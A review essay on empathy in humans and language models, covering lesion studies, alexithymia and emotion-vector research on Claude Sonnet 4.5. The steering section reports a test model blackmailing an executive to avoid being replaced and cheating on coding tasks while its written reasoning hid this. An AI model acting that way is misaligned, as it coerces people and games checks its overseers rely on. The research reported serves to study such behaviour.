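Here "normal" means not significantly different from healthy people. The opposite patterns in the two frontal groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, depression or the size of the injury. However, no group recognised emotions normally while sharing them less. The patients with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus lost both emotion identification and emotional empathy, as many alexithymic people seem to. The ventromedial patients kept both but had trouble with theory of mind.

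The evidence about sharing is also indirect, because the Interpersonal Reactivity Index has no scale for it. When the researchers analysed its scales separately, the patients with inferior frontal damage differed significantly from the other groups only on personal distress. They were less likely to agree with statements such as "being in a tense emotional situation scares me". This might mean they respond less to others, or just that they stay calm.

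Other researchers have found that ventromedial damage does impair emotion recognition. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (Scheffer, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which patients with this damage had trouble reading faces, especially fearful and disgusted ones, and had weaker bodily responses to pictures of people in pain. Schneider and Koenigs (2017) list emotion recognition, bodily arousal and empathy among the abilities that ventromedial damage disrupts. If these findings are right, ventromedial patients lose some of their ability to recognise emotions as well as some of their affective response, and the double dissociation is less clear than it looked in 2009.

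Inconsistent terms also cause confusion. *Intersections and Divergences Between Empathizing and Mentalizing* suggests that the ventromedial cortex is necessary for affective empathy but not for cognitive empathy, the opposite of Shamay-Tsoory's conclusion. But its evidence comes from patients who failed to understand the feelings behind an ironic remark, and understanding what a speaker feels is cognitive empathy.

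### The EmpaToM task

In 2015 Philipp Kanske, Tania Singer and colleagues published a task called the EmpaToM, which measures emotional response and theory of mind in the same people. Participants in a scanner watch short videos of people describing distressing or neutral events in their lives. After each video, participants rate how they feel and how much compassion they have for the speaker, then answer a multiple-choice question. Half the questions require them to infer what the speaker thinks, and the rest require only reasoning about facts.

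In a study of 178 healthy adults, distressing videos produced more activity in the anterior insula than neutral ones did. Questions about what the speaker in a video was thinking were associated with more activity in the temporoparietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain. People with a stronger response in the network that includes the anterior insula felt worse after distressing videos but were no better at the questions, while a stronger response in the network that includes the temporoparietal junction went with more correct answers but not with feeling worse. In 2016 the same team reported that people's scores for sharing emotions and for understanding others' thoughts were uncorrelated.

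If the two abilities are independent, people who understand others well but respond little to them should be fairly common. One person in 16 would be in the top quarter for theory of mind and the bottom quarter for emotional response, or about 11 people in a sample of 178. They would not need to have a psychiatric condition or a brain injury.

A correlation of zero in a sample this size has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.15 to 0.15. Random measurement error could also hide a weak relationship. If each measure had a reliability of 0.6, a true correlation of 0.25 would appear as 0.15. A strong relationship is still unlikely.

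The independence may not extend to identifying emotions, because the difficult questions were about the speaker's thoughts and intentions. Participants did not have to name an emotion, and the researchers did not compare participants' feelings with the emotion they attributed to the speaker. The EmpaToM therefore separates emotional response from theory of mind, much as the brain injuries did, but it does not show whether people who share emotions less are just as good at recognising an emotion in a face.

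The two abilities can also interfere with each other. In the 2016 analysis, activity in the anterior insula seemed to suppress activity in the temporoparietal junction during very distressing stories, and people who showed this effect more strongly did worse on the questions about thoughts. *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions* also concludes from recent meta-analyses that the two networks are separate but interact. Someone who is less upset by a friend's story might therefore understand it better.

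### Judging a pain one has never felt

People born unable to feel pain cannot literally share another person's pain, so studying them can test how much recognising a feeling depends on having had it. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues studied 12 people with this condition. The participants rated the pain of imaginary injuries described in words much as other people did, and they were as good as others at judging how much pain a face expressed.

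People who have never felt pain did worse when Danziger's team showed them videos of accidents in which the victim had no visible or audible reaction. They gave lower and more variable estimates of the pain than other people did, and felt less aversion. They can't use their own experience to judge how much a crushed hand hurts, so they have to rely on the victim's expression or on general knowledge about injuries.

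The patients also seemed to rely on a general responsiveness to other people's emotions. Those who scored higher on a questionnaire about emotional empathy thought the victims were in more pain. The comparison group showed no such relationship, perhaps because people who have felt pain can judge an injury without emotional empathy. According to *Walking a fine line*, when Danziger's team scanned patients in 2009, those with higher scores on the same questionnaire had more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Damage to this region disrupts theory of mind in Shamay-Tsoory's patients.

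So people can recognise a sensation that they have never had, at least when someone's face shows it. This counts against any theory in which the observer must reproduce the other person's state to know what it is. But these patients have felt fear and sadness, and those who respond most emotionally to other people seem to rate those people's pain highest. Their case shows that recognising a feeling does not require having the same feeling, but it is little evidence about whether recognition requires some feeling.

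### Distress that people cannot name

Alexithymia sometimes seems to leave a person upset by someone's suffering but unable to say what either of them feels, which is the reverse of the popular picture of psychopathy. In several of the studies already described, people with higher TAS-20 scores reported more personal distress.

This is hard to reconcile with the weaker insula response that Bird found in alexithymic men watching a partner receive shocks. If alexithymic people are more distressed by other people's suffering, we might expect their insula to respond more strongly.

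One explanation is that the insula response reflects awareness of a specific feeling, while the distress is a more general arousal. An alexithymic woman whose friend is grieving might notice only a tight chest and an urge to leave. Not knowing what she feels would also make the feeling harder to control. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* notes that alexithymic people tend to hide their emotions and less often calm themselves by thinking differently about the situation, which requires some idea of what they are feeling. Her distress could then grow even if she shared little of her friend's grief.

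A simpler explanation may be that anxious people tend to score high on both the personal distress scale and the TAS-20. The evidence for more distress comes from questionnaires about how people usually react, and the personal distress scale mostly concerns tense situations and emergencies. When experimenters have recorded reactions to a particular person's suffering, they have not found more distress. The alexithymic men in Bird's study rated their partners' shocks as no more unpleasant than other men did, and the alexithymic participants in Alkan Härtwig's study reported less arousal than others when they saw pictures of unhappy people.

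If alexithymic people have strong reactions that they don't identify, their skin conductance should rise when they see someone suffer, even if they report feeling little. If they are instead just more anxious in general, it should rise about as much during a stressful task in which nobody suffers. Alkan Härtwig's alexithymic participants had lower skin conductance, which counts against the first explanation, but only weakly, because so few of the recordings were usable.

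### Whether caring requires sharing

Sharing a feeling does not guarantee concern for the person who has it. In *The modulation of somatosensory resonance by psychopathic traits and empathy*, male students with more psychopathic traits showed a stronger touch-related brain response to pictures of painful situations, yet reported less empathic concern. The experiment measured a response to the bodily side of pain, which is only part of what a sufferer feels. But a torturer benefits from knowing, and perhaps from sensing, what hurts. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* similarly notes that people can use empathy to hurt as well as to help.

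Sharing someone's distress can even make it harder to help them. Bufalari and Ionta suggest that acupuncturists respond less to the sight of needles because distress would make them worse at their job. Olga Klimecki, Singer and colleagues found in 2014 that training volunteers to share other people's suffering made them feel worse when they watched videos of it, and increased activity in the anterior insula. When the same volunteers then trained in compassion, their negative feelings subsided, their positive feelings increased, and activity rose in a different set of brain regions. They could care about the people in the videos without feeling as bad as those people did.

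Concern therefore doesn't require a matching emotion, but evidence from ventromedial patients suggests it may still require some emotional response to the other person. Scheffer and colleagues let 13 of these patients choose repeatedly between imagining the feelings of a child refugee in a photograph and describing the child's appearance. The patients chose to imagine the feelings 47% of the time, compared with 37% for healthy people, so they were not avoiding empathy.

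But similar patients behaved differently when money was at stake. Scheffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then divided money with that person. Healthy people offered more to a partner who they thought was suffering, but ventromedial patients did not. The patients may have understood that the person was suffering without this affecting their offer. Their known difficulties with recognising emotions and making decisions could also have contributed.

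In studies of moral judgement, participants usually decide whether it is acceptable to harm one person to save several. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex approve of this more often than other people do, and in 2016 Indrajeet Patil, Giorgia Silani and colleagues found a similar tendency in autistic adults with more alexithymia. Reduced empathic concern statistically explained this tendency. Autistic traits had the opposite effect, through greater personal distress. As a group, the autistic adults judged the dilemmas much as other people did.

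This fits the idea that alexithymia weakens concern, but people can approve of a sacrifice that saves more lives without caring less. The results for psychopathy are also hard to interpret. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that manipulative and antisocial traits predicted more approval of such sacrifices, while the emotional coldness central to psychopathy predicted less. These links appeared only when the task included emotional feedback.

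A more direct measure is how reluctant people are to cause harm. According to *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*, patients with dementia who had more callous and unemotional traits were less reluctant to harm both others and themselves. Their indifference may therefore come from a generally dulled response to harm rather than a specific failure to share other people's feelings.

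In *Empathy and altruistic behavior in antisocial violent offenders with psychopathic traits* (Mayer, 2018), violent offenders and a comparison group watched videos designed to evoke empathy, then could share money with another person. The offenders gave less overall, but both groups gave substantially more after these videos than after neutral ones. Like Meffert's result, this suggests that some people who seem indifferent can respond when something directs their attention to another person's feelings.

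None of these studies found people who care about others while feeling nothing. Klimecki's volunteers felt warmth instead of distress, and people who have never felt pain can still be upset by a pained face. The human evidence shows that people can feel concern without matching another person's emotion, but it can't show whether concern is possible without any emotion.

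## How language models recognise, describe and represent emotions

Everyone in the human studies had emotions of some kind, so those studies could not show what recognition looks like without any feeling. A large language model might recognise emotions without feeling them. Developers train it to predict text using a huge body of human writing, then train it further to play the part of a helpful assistant. Psychologists can test how well a model recognises emotions much as they test people. Testing whether it shares them is harder, because self-reports and bodily responses are evidence of shared feeling only if the subject has feelings.

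### Tests of emotional understanding

Language models have done well on tests of emotional understanding for several years. In 2023, Elyoseph and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT outscored the general population on the Levels of Emotional Awareness Scale, Richard Lane's alternative to the TAS-20. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports that six models, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek, averaged 81% on five standard tests, compared with 56% for the people in the tests' original validation studies.

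Only two of the five tests measure emotion identification. In one item from the Situational Test of Emotion Understanding (STEU), an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses which of five emotions Alfonso will most likely feel. The models scored 78% on the STEU and people scored 60%. The other test uses longer stories in which a character feels two emotions, together or in succession. The models scored 85% on that test and people scored 67%. The remaining three tests concern how best to handle one's own or someone else's emotions.

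The size of the models' lead depends on the people in the comparison. *Heartificial Intelligence* (Williams and Rosman, 2025) also used the STEU, but took its human scores from 118 psychology students in Sydney, who averaged 71%. Schlegel's models lead those students by seven points instead of 18. In Williams and Rosman's tests, GPT-4o scored 80%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro (71%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (73%) did about as well as the students. The researchers tested all of these models between June 2024 and January 2025, so current models would probably score higher.

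Some of the test questions may have been in the models' training data, since the items for both emotion-identification tests are online. But memorisation can't explain everything, because ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests. Schlegel and colleagues gave the old and new versions to 467 people, and the new tests were as hard overall as the old ones. On a short form of the STEU, participants chose the official answer 63% of the time, and on ChatGPT-4's version they chose the answer it had marked as correct 62% of the time.

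A high score on the STEU shows knowledge of what people usually feel. The test's answers come from appraisal theory, which holds that an emotion depends on how someone evaluates an event. Its characters are fictional, so no real person can contradict the answer key. In the Self to Other Model, taking the test relies mainly on the situation understanding system, which on its own would miss the bereaved woman's relief.

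Models are worse at identifying emotions that people hide. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, tested nine models from 2025 in Chinese and English. GPT-5 identified openly expressed emotions 67% of the time in Chinese and 60% in English, but hidden ones only 58% in Chinese and 32% in English. No model exceeded 39% on hidden emotions in English. In one scenario, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature, and the colleague asks whether he has any specific suggestions. Most models took the question as a sign of hurt, but the answer key listed dissatisfaction.

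*PerSo* (2026) reports that newer models correctly inferred emotions in persuasion scenarios between 20.5% and 59% of the time, depending on the model, while most scored between 60% and 80.5% on intentions. The best human performance was slightly higher on both. Human annotators also agreed with one another least about emotions, so part of the problem may be that the scenarios allow more than one reasonable answer.

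Recognising an emotion is also different from responding to it well, and a model can be good at one and poor at the other. Lv and colleagues rated models' emotional conversations by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5 had the second-highest average on the Chinese tests of recognition and reasoning but came last in Chinese conversation. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two scores, calculated from the published averages, was −0.25 in Chinese and −0.08 in English. With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for the Chinese figure runs from about −0.78 to 0.50, so the two abilities could still be related.

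### Asking a model what it feels

Williams and Rosman tested 11 models for cognitive and affective empathy separately, and concluded that the larger ones had more cognitive empathy than people but much less affective empathy. The claim about cognitive empathy is too strong. Three models got full marks on a test about misunderstandings, bluffs and white lies, but the human comparison groups were all children. On a test of recognising emotions in photographs of eyes, GPT-4o averaged 83% and students in Milan averaged 67%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 40%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised happiness only 6% of the time.

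The researchers measured affective empathy with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire. Respondents rate how often each of 16 statements is true of them, for example that they get excited when someone else is excited. Total scores range from 0 to 64. GPT-4o scored 14, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 12, while psychology students averaged about 44.5. Five of the other models scored zero.

The questionnaire seems not to have worked as intended for the models that scored zero. Half of its statements describe a lack of empathy, and agreeing with them lowers the score. A respondent who answered "never" to everything would therefore score 32. To reach zero, a model would have to claim, for instance, that it always becomes irritated when someone cries and always changes the subject when a friend mentions a problem. These models more likely declined to answer, or gave no usable answer, and so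 got no points.

Even a properly completed questionnaire couldn't measure shared feeling in a model. Developers train assistants in how to talk about themselves, and could train the same model to claim deep sympathy or none. This would change its score a great deal without necessarily changing anything else about how it processes a user's distress. A model trained on many accounts of empathic people could also get a perfect score by predicting how such a person would answer.

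People can give misleading answers too, but psychologists can check them against skin conductance or the accounts of partners and relatives. Those checks work because researchers already know that people have feelings and roughly how feelings affect the body, whereas they don't know whether models have feelings at all. Williams and Rosman acknowledge that self-report is a doubtful measure of affective empathy, yet they attribute the low scores to models lacking genuine emotional experience. That may be true, but a model's score, whether low or high, isn't evidence either way.

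### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its statements about itself. As a model processes text, each layer represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers. These numbers define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space can correspond to a concept. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for directions that correspond to emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

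They began with a list of 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, the model wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who felt that emotion. This makes 1,200 stories per emotion and about 205,000 in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through what the character did, said and thought. The researchers then ran the stories through the model, recorded its activity and calculated an emotion vector for each word:

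vector for "sad" = average activity in the "sad" stories − average activity across all emotions.

The subtraction removes what the stories have in common, such as their narrative form. The researchers also removed patterns of activity that varied in emotionally neutral conversations. They measured how active a vector was at a given point in a new text by how far the model's activity there lay in the vector's direction.

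The vectors became more active when users described emotional situations without naming an emotion. When a user wrote that a dog had died that morning after 14 years, the "sad" vector became more active just before the model's reply. A message about someone trying to break into the user's apartment activated the "afraid" vector, and one about an eviction notice after 18 months without work activated the "desperate" vector. The "loving" vector became more active in all 12 situations in the test, happy or unhappy, which the researchers connect with the model's tendency to reply with empathy.

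To check that the vectors respond to meaning and not just to emotional words, the researchers changed a single number in a user's message. The user says that he feels great after taking a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" vector is more active in the later layers of the network when the dose is 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, than when it is 1,000. The early layers show no clear difference, presumably because the model has not yet combined the number with the rest of the message.

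In this case, the user says he feels wonderful, so a listener who shared that feeling would be pleased. The model's activity instead resembles the alarm of someone who sees a danger the user has missed. If this activity corresponds to any part of human empathy, it is closer to empathic concern than to affect sharing.

### Whose emotion a vector represents

The "sad" vector might represent the user's sadness, the tone of the reply the model is about to write, or something like sadness of the model's own. In most conversations about a loss, the user's message and a suitable reply are both sad. To separate the user's emotion from the reply's, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that called for a reply with a different emotion from the user's. In one, the user says AI systems make him nervous, and a calm reply would be appropriate.

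Vector activity at the end of these messages correlated only weakly with activity just before the reply (0.11). Activity just before the reply correlated more strongly with the reply's emotional content (0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59). So the vectors mostly follow the emotion in the message while the model reads it, then follow the emotion in what the model is about to write just before it replies.

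The researchers then used conversations in which the two speakers' emotions varied independently, such as an excited human talking to a melancholy assistant. They calculated separate vectors for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's emotion. For any given emotion, these two vectors were nearly at right angles, so the model represents "the current speaker is sad" and "the other speaker is sad" differently. The vectors for the other speaker also seemed to partly represent how the current speaker might react.

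But neither set was specific to the assistant. The vector for a sad human during the human's turn was almost the same as the one for a sad assistant during the assistant's turn. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the two speakers with "Person 1" and "Person 2". In Bird and Viding's model, a switch between self and other lets an observer distinguish their own feelings from someone else's, and "self" always means the same person. The corresponding distinction in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is between the current speaker and the other speaker, and the roles swap with every turn.

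This makes it difficult to attribute any of the activity to the model's own emotion. The "sad" vector could be active because of a grieving user, a sad character in a novel or the assistant's own reply. The anterior insula presents a similar problem, since it responds both to people's own pain and to other people's. But researchers can compare the insula's response to a partner's pain with its response to pain that they know the participant feels. They have no comparable case in which they know that a model feels an emotion.

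Human emotions also tend to last. Someone who has just heard terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but a model's emotion vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another detector to find emotions that a speaker had but did not necessarily show. Its accuracy across 15 emotions was between 39% and 83%, depending on the type of conversation, compared with 7% for guessing. On ordinary documents, it responded only weakly, and mostly to passages with no obvious emotion. The researchers therefore found no convincing evidence of a lasting mood. They note that a model may not need one, because it can use the earlier conversation whenever an emotion becomes relevant again.

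### Changing the vectors

An emotion vector could be active without affecting what the model does. The researchers tested for an effect by adding emotion vectors to the model's internal activity or subtracting them, a technique called steering. They first asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, which ranged from earning someone's trust to helping to defraud elderly people. They then steered the model with an emotion vector while it processed an activity's description. The "blissful" vector raised the activity's score by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303, on a scale where the most and least popular activities differed by well over a thousand.

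Steering also changed more serious behaviour. In one scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant that learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the executive in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. Adding "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common, so the effect does not depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant.

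In another experiment, researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. It cheated about 5% of the time when they subtracted the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they added it. In one example with the vector added, the model's written reasoning showed no sign of desperation, which is another reason not to rely on a model's own words as evidence of what is going on inside it.

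The experiments with the "loving" vector are the most relevant to empathy. A user says his paintings predict disasters and he is now scared to paint. Without steering, the model politely explains why coincidences can seem meaningful and suggests a way to test the belief. With more of the "loving" vector, it treats this supposed ability as a gift and encourages him to paint hopeful scenes. With less, it disputes the belief more bluntly. Making the model warmer in this way did not improve its judgement of what would help the user.

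Steering therefore shows that the vectors help produce the model's behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues call the resulting patterns "functional emotions", meaning that the model behaves somewhat as a person with the emotion would. They state that this does not imply any subjective experience, and suggest treating their results as evidence about how models represent emotion concepts, not as evidence that models feel emotions as humans do.

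In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think that even the term "functional emotions" is too strong. In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body for action, and these changes last for a while. In their view, a model's emotion vectors influence what it writes only as any other information in the conversation would, without reorganising how it processes information. They also argue that the same emotion produces different patterns of brain activity on different occasions, whereas each of the model's emotions has one consistent vector.

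The argument about consistency is weaker than the one about reorganisation. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, so it would look consistent even if the activity varied greatly between stories. Human brain activity also has some consistent patterns, as Krishnan's and Zhou's results for pain show. The argument about reorganisation has some support, because steering with "desperate" changed how the model pursued a task over many steps, which seems like more than a change of wording. But the researchers did not show that the steering narrowed what the model attended to, or that the change would outlast the situation that caused it.

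### Following an emotion into the reply

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, asked how much of a user's emotion carries over into a model's reply. They studied a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using conversations in which people described situations that had made them feel a particular emotion. They chose ten emotions, including sadness, fury and gratitude, and 400 descriptions for each.

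They first trained probes, simple statistical classifiers that predict which emotion a description is about from a model's internal activity. The best probe used activity from the 11th of the model's 28 layers and correctly classified 63.6% of new descriptions, compared with 10% for guessing and 54.6% for a classifier that used only the words in the descriptions.

The comparison with words is more informative, because a description containing "scared" is easy to classify as fear without any understanding of the situation. The nine-point gap means that the probe classified about 72 more of the 800 test descriptions correctly. That is too many to be due to chance, but most of the probe's success could still come from vocabulary. A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the model. Steering, which Sofroniew and colleagues used, can show whether the model uses it.

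The researchers then had the model reply to 200 messages, 20 for each emotion, and measured how closely each message and each reply matched the emotion in question. Their method resembles the one for emotion vectors. For each emotion e, they calculated a direction

dₑ = μₑ − μ,

where μₑ is the average activity for descriptions of that emotion and μ is the average for all ten emotions. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between this direction and the activity for a given text. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated.

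Average alignment was 0.239 for the users' messages and 0.125 for the replies, and it was lower in the reply in 77% of cases. The change depended on the emotion:

| User's emotion | Fall in alignment from message to reply |
|---|---|
| grateful | −0.070 (a rise) |
| hopeful | 0.017 |
| lonely | 0.077 |
| sad | 0.085 |
| afraid | 0.140 |
| devastated | 0.166 |
| angry | 0.229 |
| furious | 0.269 |

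Bollepally and colleagues define affective empathy as the ability to respond appropriately to someone's emotion. This doesn't require a matching state, so their measure doesn't show how much feeling the model shares. By their definition, a counsellor who feels nothing but always knows what to say would have affective empathy, while a friend who is too upset to speak would not. Their definition is closer to the final stage that Fletcher-Watson and Bird added to the Self to Other Model, in which the observer chooses a response.

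Alignment is hard to interpret even as a measure of appropriate response. A furious reply seldom helps a furious person, so the large fall for fury may mean that the model responded well. The prompt also told the model to answer as a medical assistant in one or two sentences, which encourages a measured tone. The emotion directions came from people describing what had happened to them, so any text addressed to such a person might match those directions less well. The original conversations include replies by human listeners, and if alignment fell just as much in those replies, the fall would not be evidence of anything unusual about the model.

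### What would count as sharing

The CARER task compares three ratings: the target's self-rating (T), the observer's rating of the target (O) and the observer's self-rating (S). T and O need little change to work for a language model. A person can tell a true story and rate how upset they were, and a model can read a transcript and rate how upset the person was on the same scale. The difference between T and O would be the model's identification error, which can be measured without assuming anything about whether the model has feelings. This would also test recognition better than the STEU, because a real person would supply the answer.

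The obvious way to find out how a language model feels is to ask it. Iwan Williams's *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) describes a study in which Ren and colleagues tried this with 56 models. They gave the models transcripts of conversations as though the models had taken part in them, then asked which of two conversations had made the model happier, or how happy one had made it on a scale from 1 to 7. Across 42 models, the two kinds of answer had an average correlation of 0.47, and they agreed more closely in more capable models.

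Consistent answers may show that something stable produces them, but not that it is a pleasant or unpleasant state. Williams argues that they could equally reflect a preference, a judgement about which conversation was better, a feeling the model attributes to someone else, or role-play. Attributing feelings to someone else is the biggest worry for measuring affect sharing. Suppose a model rates a user's distress at 8. When asked about its own distress, it might repeat the 8, which would make O − S zero, a perfect score for sharing. If its developers had trained it to deny having feelings, it might answer 0, which would make the gap 8. Despite the different scores, the model might process the user's story in the same way in both cases.

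Researchers could instead define S by the model's internal activity, for example by how active the "sad" vector is when the model begins its reply. This would avoid the problem of trained answers, but there is no agreed way to convert a vector's activity, or a heartbeat, into points on a scale of distress. The activity may also reflect only the tone of the coming reply. A novelist can write a sad sentence without being sad, and a model may need the "sad" vector just to write one.

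A stricter definition would require the state to have effects beyond the reply. After a user describes a bereavement, researchers could ask the model to choose between activities unrelated to the conversation. If its choices shifted as they do when researchers add the "sad" vector, and returned to normal when they subtracted it, the user's sadness would have produced a state in the model that works somewhat like sadness. Researchers would also need to rule out that the model was just being tactful towards a grieving user, perhaps by checking whether its choices also shift after it reads a sad story that isn't about the user.

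The same experiment could test whether recognition depends on that state. Rütgen and Lamm found that a placebo painkiller reduced people's responses to both their own pain and other people's. In a model, researchers could subtract the present speaker's "sad" vector and check whether the model still rated the user's distress accurately. If it did, the model could recognise sadness without the internal state that most resembles having it. If its ratings became less accurate, recognition and this state would depend on each other, as Bird and Viding propose for people.

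Sofroniew and colleagues showed in separate tests that users' messages activate emotion vectors and that artificially adding vectors changes the model's choices. These findings do not establish that the activity caused by a user's message is strong enough, or lasts long enough, to change unrelated choices. Their results also give some reason to doubt that this activity would match the user's emotion. When the user's feelings and a suitable reply differed, the activity just before the reply matched the reply's emotional tone, and the "loving" vector rose whatever the user felt. Responding warmly to every kind of news is something like concern rather than sharing the user's emotion.

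Training that follows a model's initial learning from text can also change these responses. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after this training. When a user wrote that the model was the only one who really listened, the later version had more activity along vectors such as "weary" and "gloomy" and less along "elated" and "jealous". Whatever corresponds to S in a model therefore depends partly on its developers' choices, even if they didn't aim for a particular emotion.

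### Representing, being influenced and feeling

Claims that a model shares a user's sadness can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model represents the user's sadness | researchers can detect it in the model's activity, and it depends on meaning as well as wording | strong for Claude Sonnet 4.5, modest for Llama-3.2-3B |
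| The user's sadness puts the model into a sadness-like state that shapes its own behaviour | the message causes the state, and the state changes choices beyond the reply | partial: emotion vectors can change behaviour, but only steering has shown it |
| The model feels sad | no agreed test | none |

The evidence clearly supports the first claim. When a user describes a loss or danger, the model's activity changes in ways that reflect the situation's emotional meaning. The model also distinguishes the speaker's emotion from the other party's, and together these abilities are enough for cognitive empathy.

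On the second claim, researchers have shown that emotion-related states can shape what a model does, but not that a model takes on a user's emotion in this way. Williams adds that researchers have not yet tested models for several features that pleasant and unpleasant states have in people, so even the steering results may not involve anything like a good or bad mood. Goldenberg and Gross would look for lasting changes in attention, speed and the likelihood of different responses. They do not require a body, or even conscious feeling, so better experiments could in principle meet their criteria.

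No experiment of this kind could establish the third claim by itself. Williams calls a state functional if it has the causes and effects of pleasure or displeasure, whether or not anyone experiences it. A model might have such a state and feel nothing. Psychologists rarely face this problem with people, because they can assume that a participant with a racing heart and tears in her eyes is feeling something, even if alexithymia prevents her from saying what. A model learns to describe sadness by predicting what people wrote about their own, so its descriptions would be much the same whether or not it felt anything.

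## What it would matter if an AI recognised feelings but shared none

The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* cites surveys in which nearly a quarter of American adults had used AI for emotional support or mental health advice. If language models recognise feelings but share none, these people may be missing something a human listener would have given them. The models might also be less safe, because a user's distress would not trouble them.

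### Rating replies to someone else's troubles

Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, compared replies by GPT-4 and by people to ten short first-person accounts, half of happy events and half of unhappy ones. Readers saw one human and one AI reply to each account, rated each reply's compassion from 1 to 5, and chose the better one. In two of the four experiments, the human replies came from the five best writers among ten online volunteers. In the other two, they came from five trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line.

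| Experiment | Human writers | Readers | AI lead in compassion, source hidden | AI lead, source shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | selected online volunteers | 54 | 0.58 | not tested |
| 2 | selected online volunteers | 197 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 3 | crisis-line volunteers | 247 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| 4 | crisis-line volunteers | 58 | not tested | 0.50 |

The AI replies scored higher in every comparison, and by more for unhappy events than for happy ones. In the second and third experiments, showing readers the source removed more than half of the AI's lead but not all of it. Health care studies had similar results. *Speech-touch integration for affective human–robot interaction* cites 15 comparisons in which raters didn't know who had written the replies. In 13 of these, the raters found the AI's replies more empathic than the practitioners'.

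These ratings measure how compassionate a text sounds. A reply scored well if it reflected the emotion in the account, seemed compassionate and did not seem impersonal. A writer can do all of this without feeling anything. Each comparison also used human replies from only five writers, and crisis-line volunteers normally work by telephone, where they can ask questions and use their tone of voice. The readers were also judging comfort meant for someone else.

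People may also tire of AI replies as they read more of them. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* compared 3,265 replies from six models with 1,290 from people. A single sequence of moves, such as validating the person's feelings and paraphrasing what they said, fitted 83–90% of the AI replies, though only 60–83% in a separate sample. Human replies varied more. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night for a month might notice the formula, which can't be seen in a single reply.

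According to the Association's article, the psychologist Mark Thornton attributes the high ratings to averaging. At a livestock fair in 1906, Francis Galton found that the average of several hundred guesses at an animal's weight was more accurate than most of the individual guesses. Thornton thinks a model trained on many people's words of comfort similarly produces something close to their average, without the clumsy remarks individuals make. If so, the ratings are a poor guide to whether the model feels anything.

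### The same words under another name

Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues tested people who were receiving comfort themselves. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes their nine studies, published in 2025, with more than 6,000 participants. People wrote about one of their own emotional experiences and received an AI-generated reply. The researchers told half of them that another person had written it, and that half rated the reply as more empathic than the others did. Hebrew University's *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025) reports that they also rated it as more supportive and authentic.

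The researchers prompted an AI to write replies that emphasised understanding the person's emotion, sharing it, or caring about the person. The AI label made almost no difference to ratings of the replies that emphasised understanding, but it lowered ratings of those that emphasised sharing or caring. A general dislike of AI should have lowered ratings for all three. Participants seem to have accepted that an AI could know what they felt while doubting that it felt the same or cared. A chatbot that claims only to understand may therefore lose little by disclosing that it is an AI.

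Rubin's team also let people choose between an immediate AI reply and a delayed human one. Many chose to wait. Some waited even when the human would only read their story and not reply, so they cannot have been waiting for better wording.

Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, studied whether people chose replies from a human or an AI when the sources were honestly labelled. Across four studies with 691 participants, people chose a human reply 57–62% of the time, but when they chose an AI reply, they rated it higher. In the most realistic study, 148 people described six situations from their own lives and said whether they wanted a person or an AI to respond to each. They later received real replies to up to two of the situations. They rated the AI replies about a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale,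 both for empathy and for making them feel heard.

The AI's lead depended a good deal on which human replies it was compared with. It was 0.8 to 0.9 points against replies from five undergraduate research assistants, but only about 0.2 when Wenger and colleagues used the carefully selected replies from Ovsyannikova's experiments.

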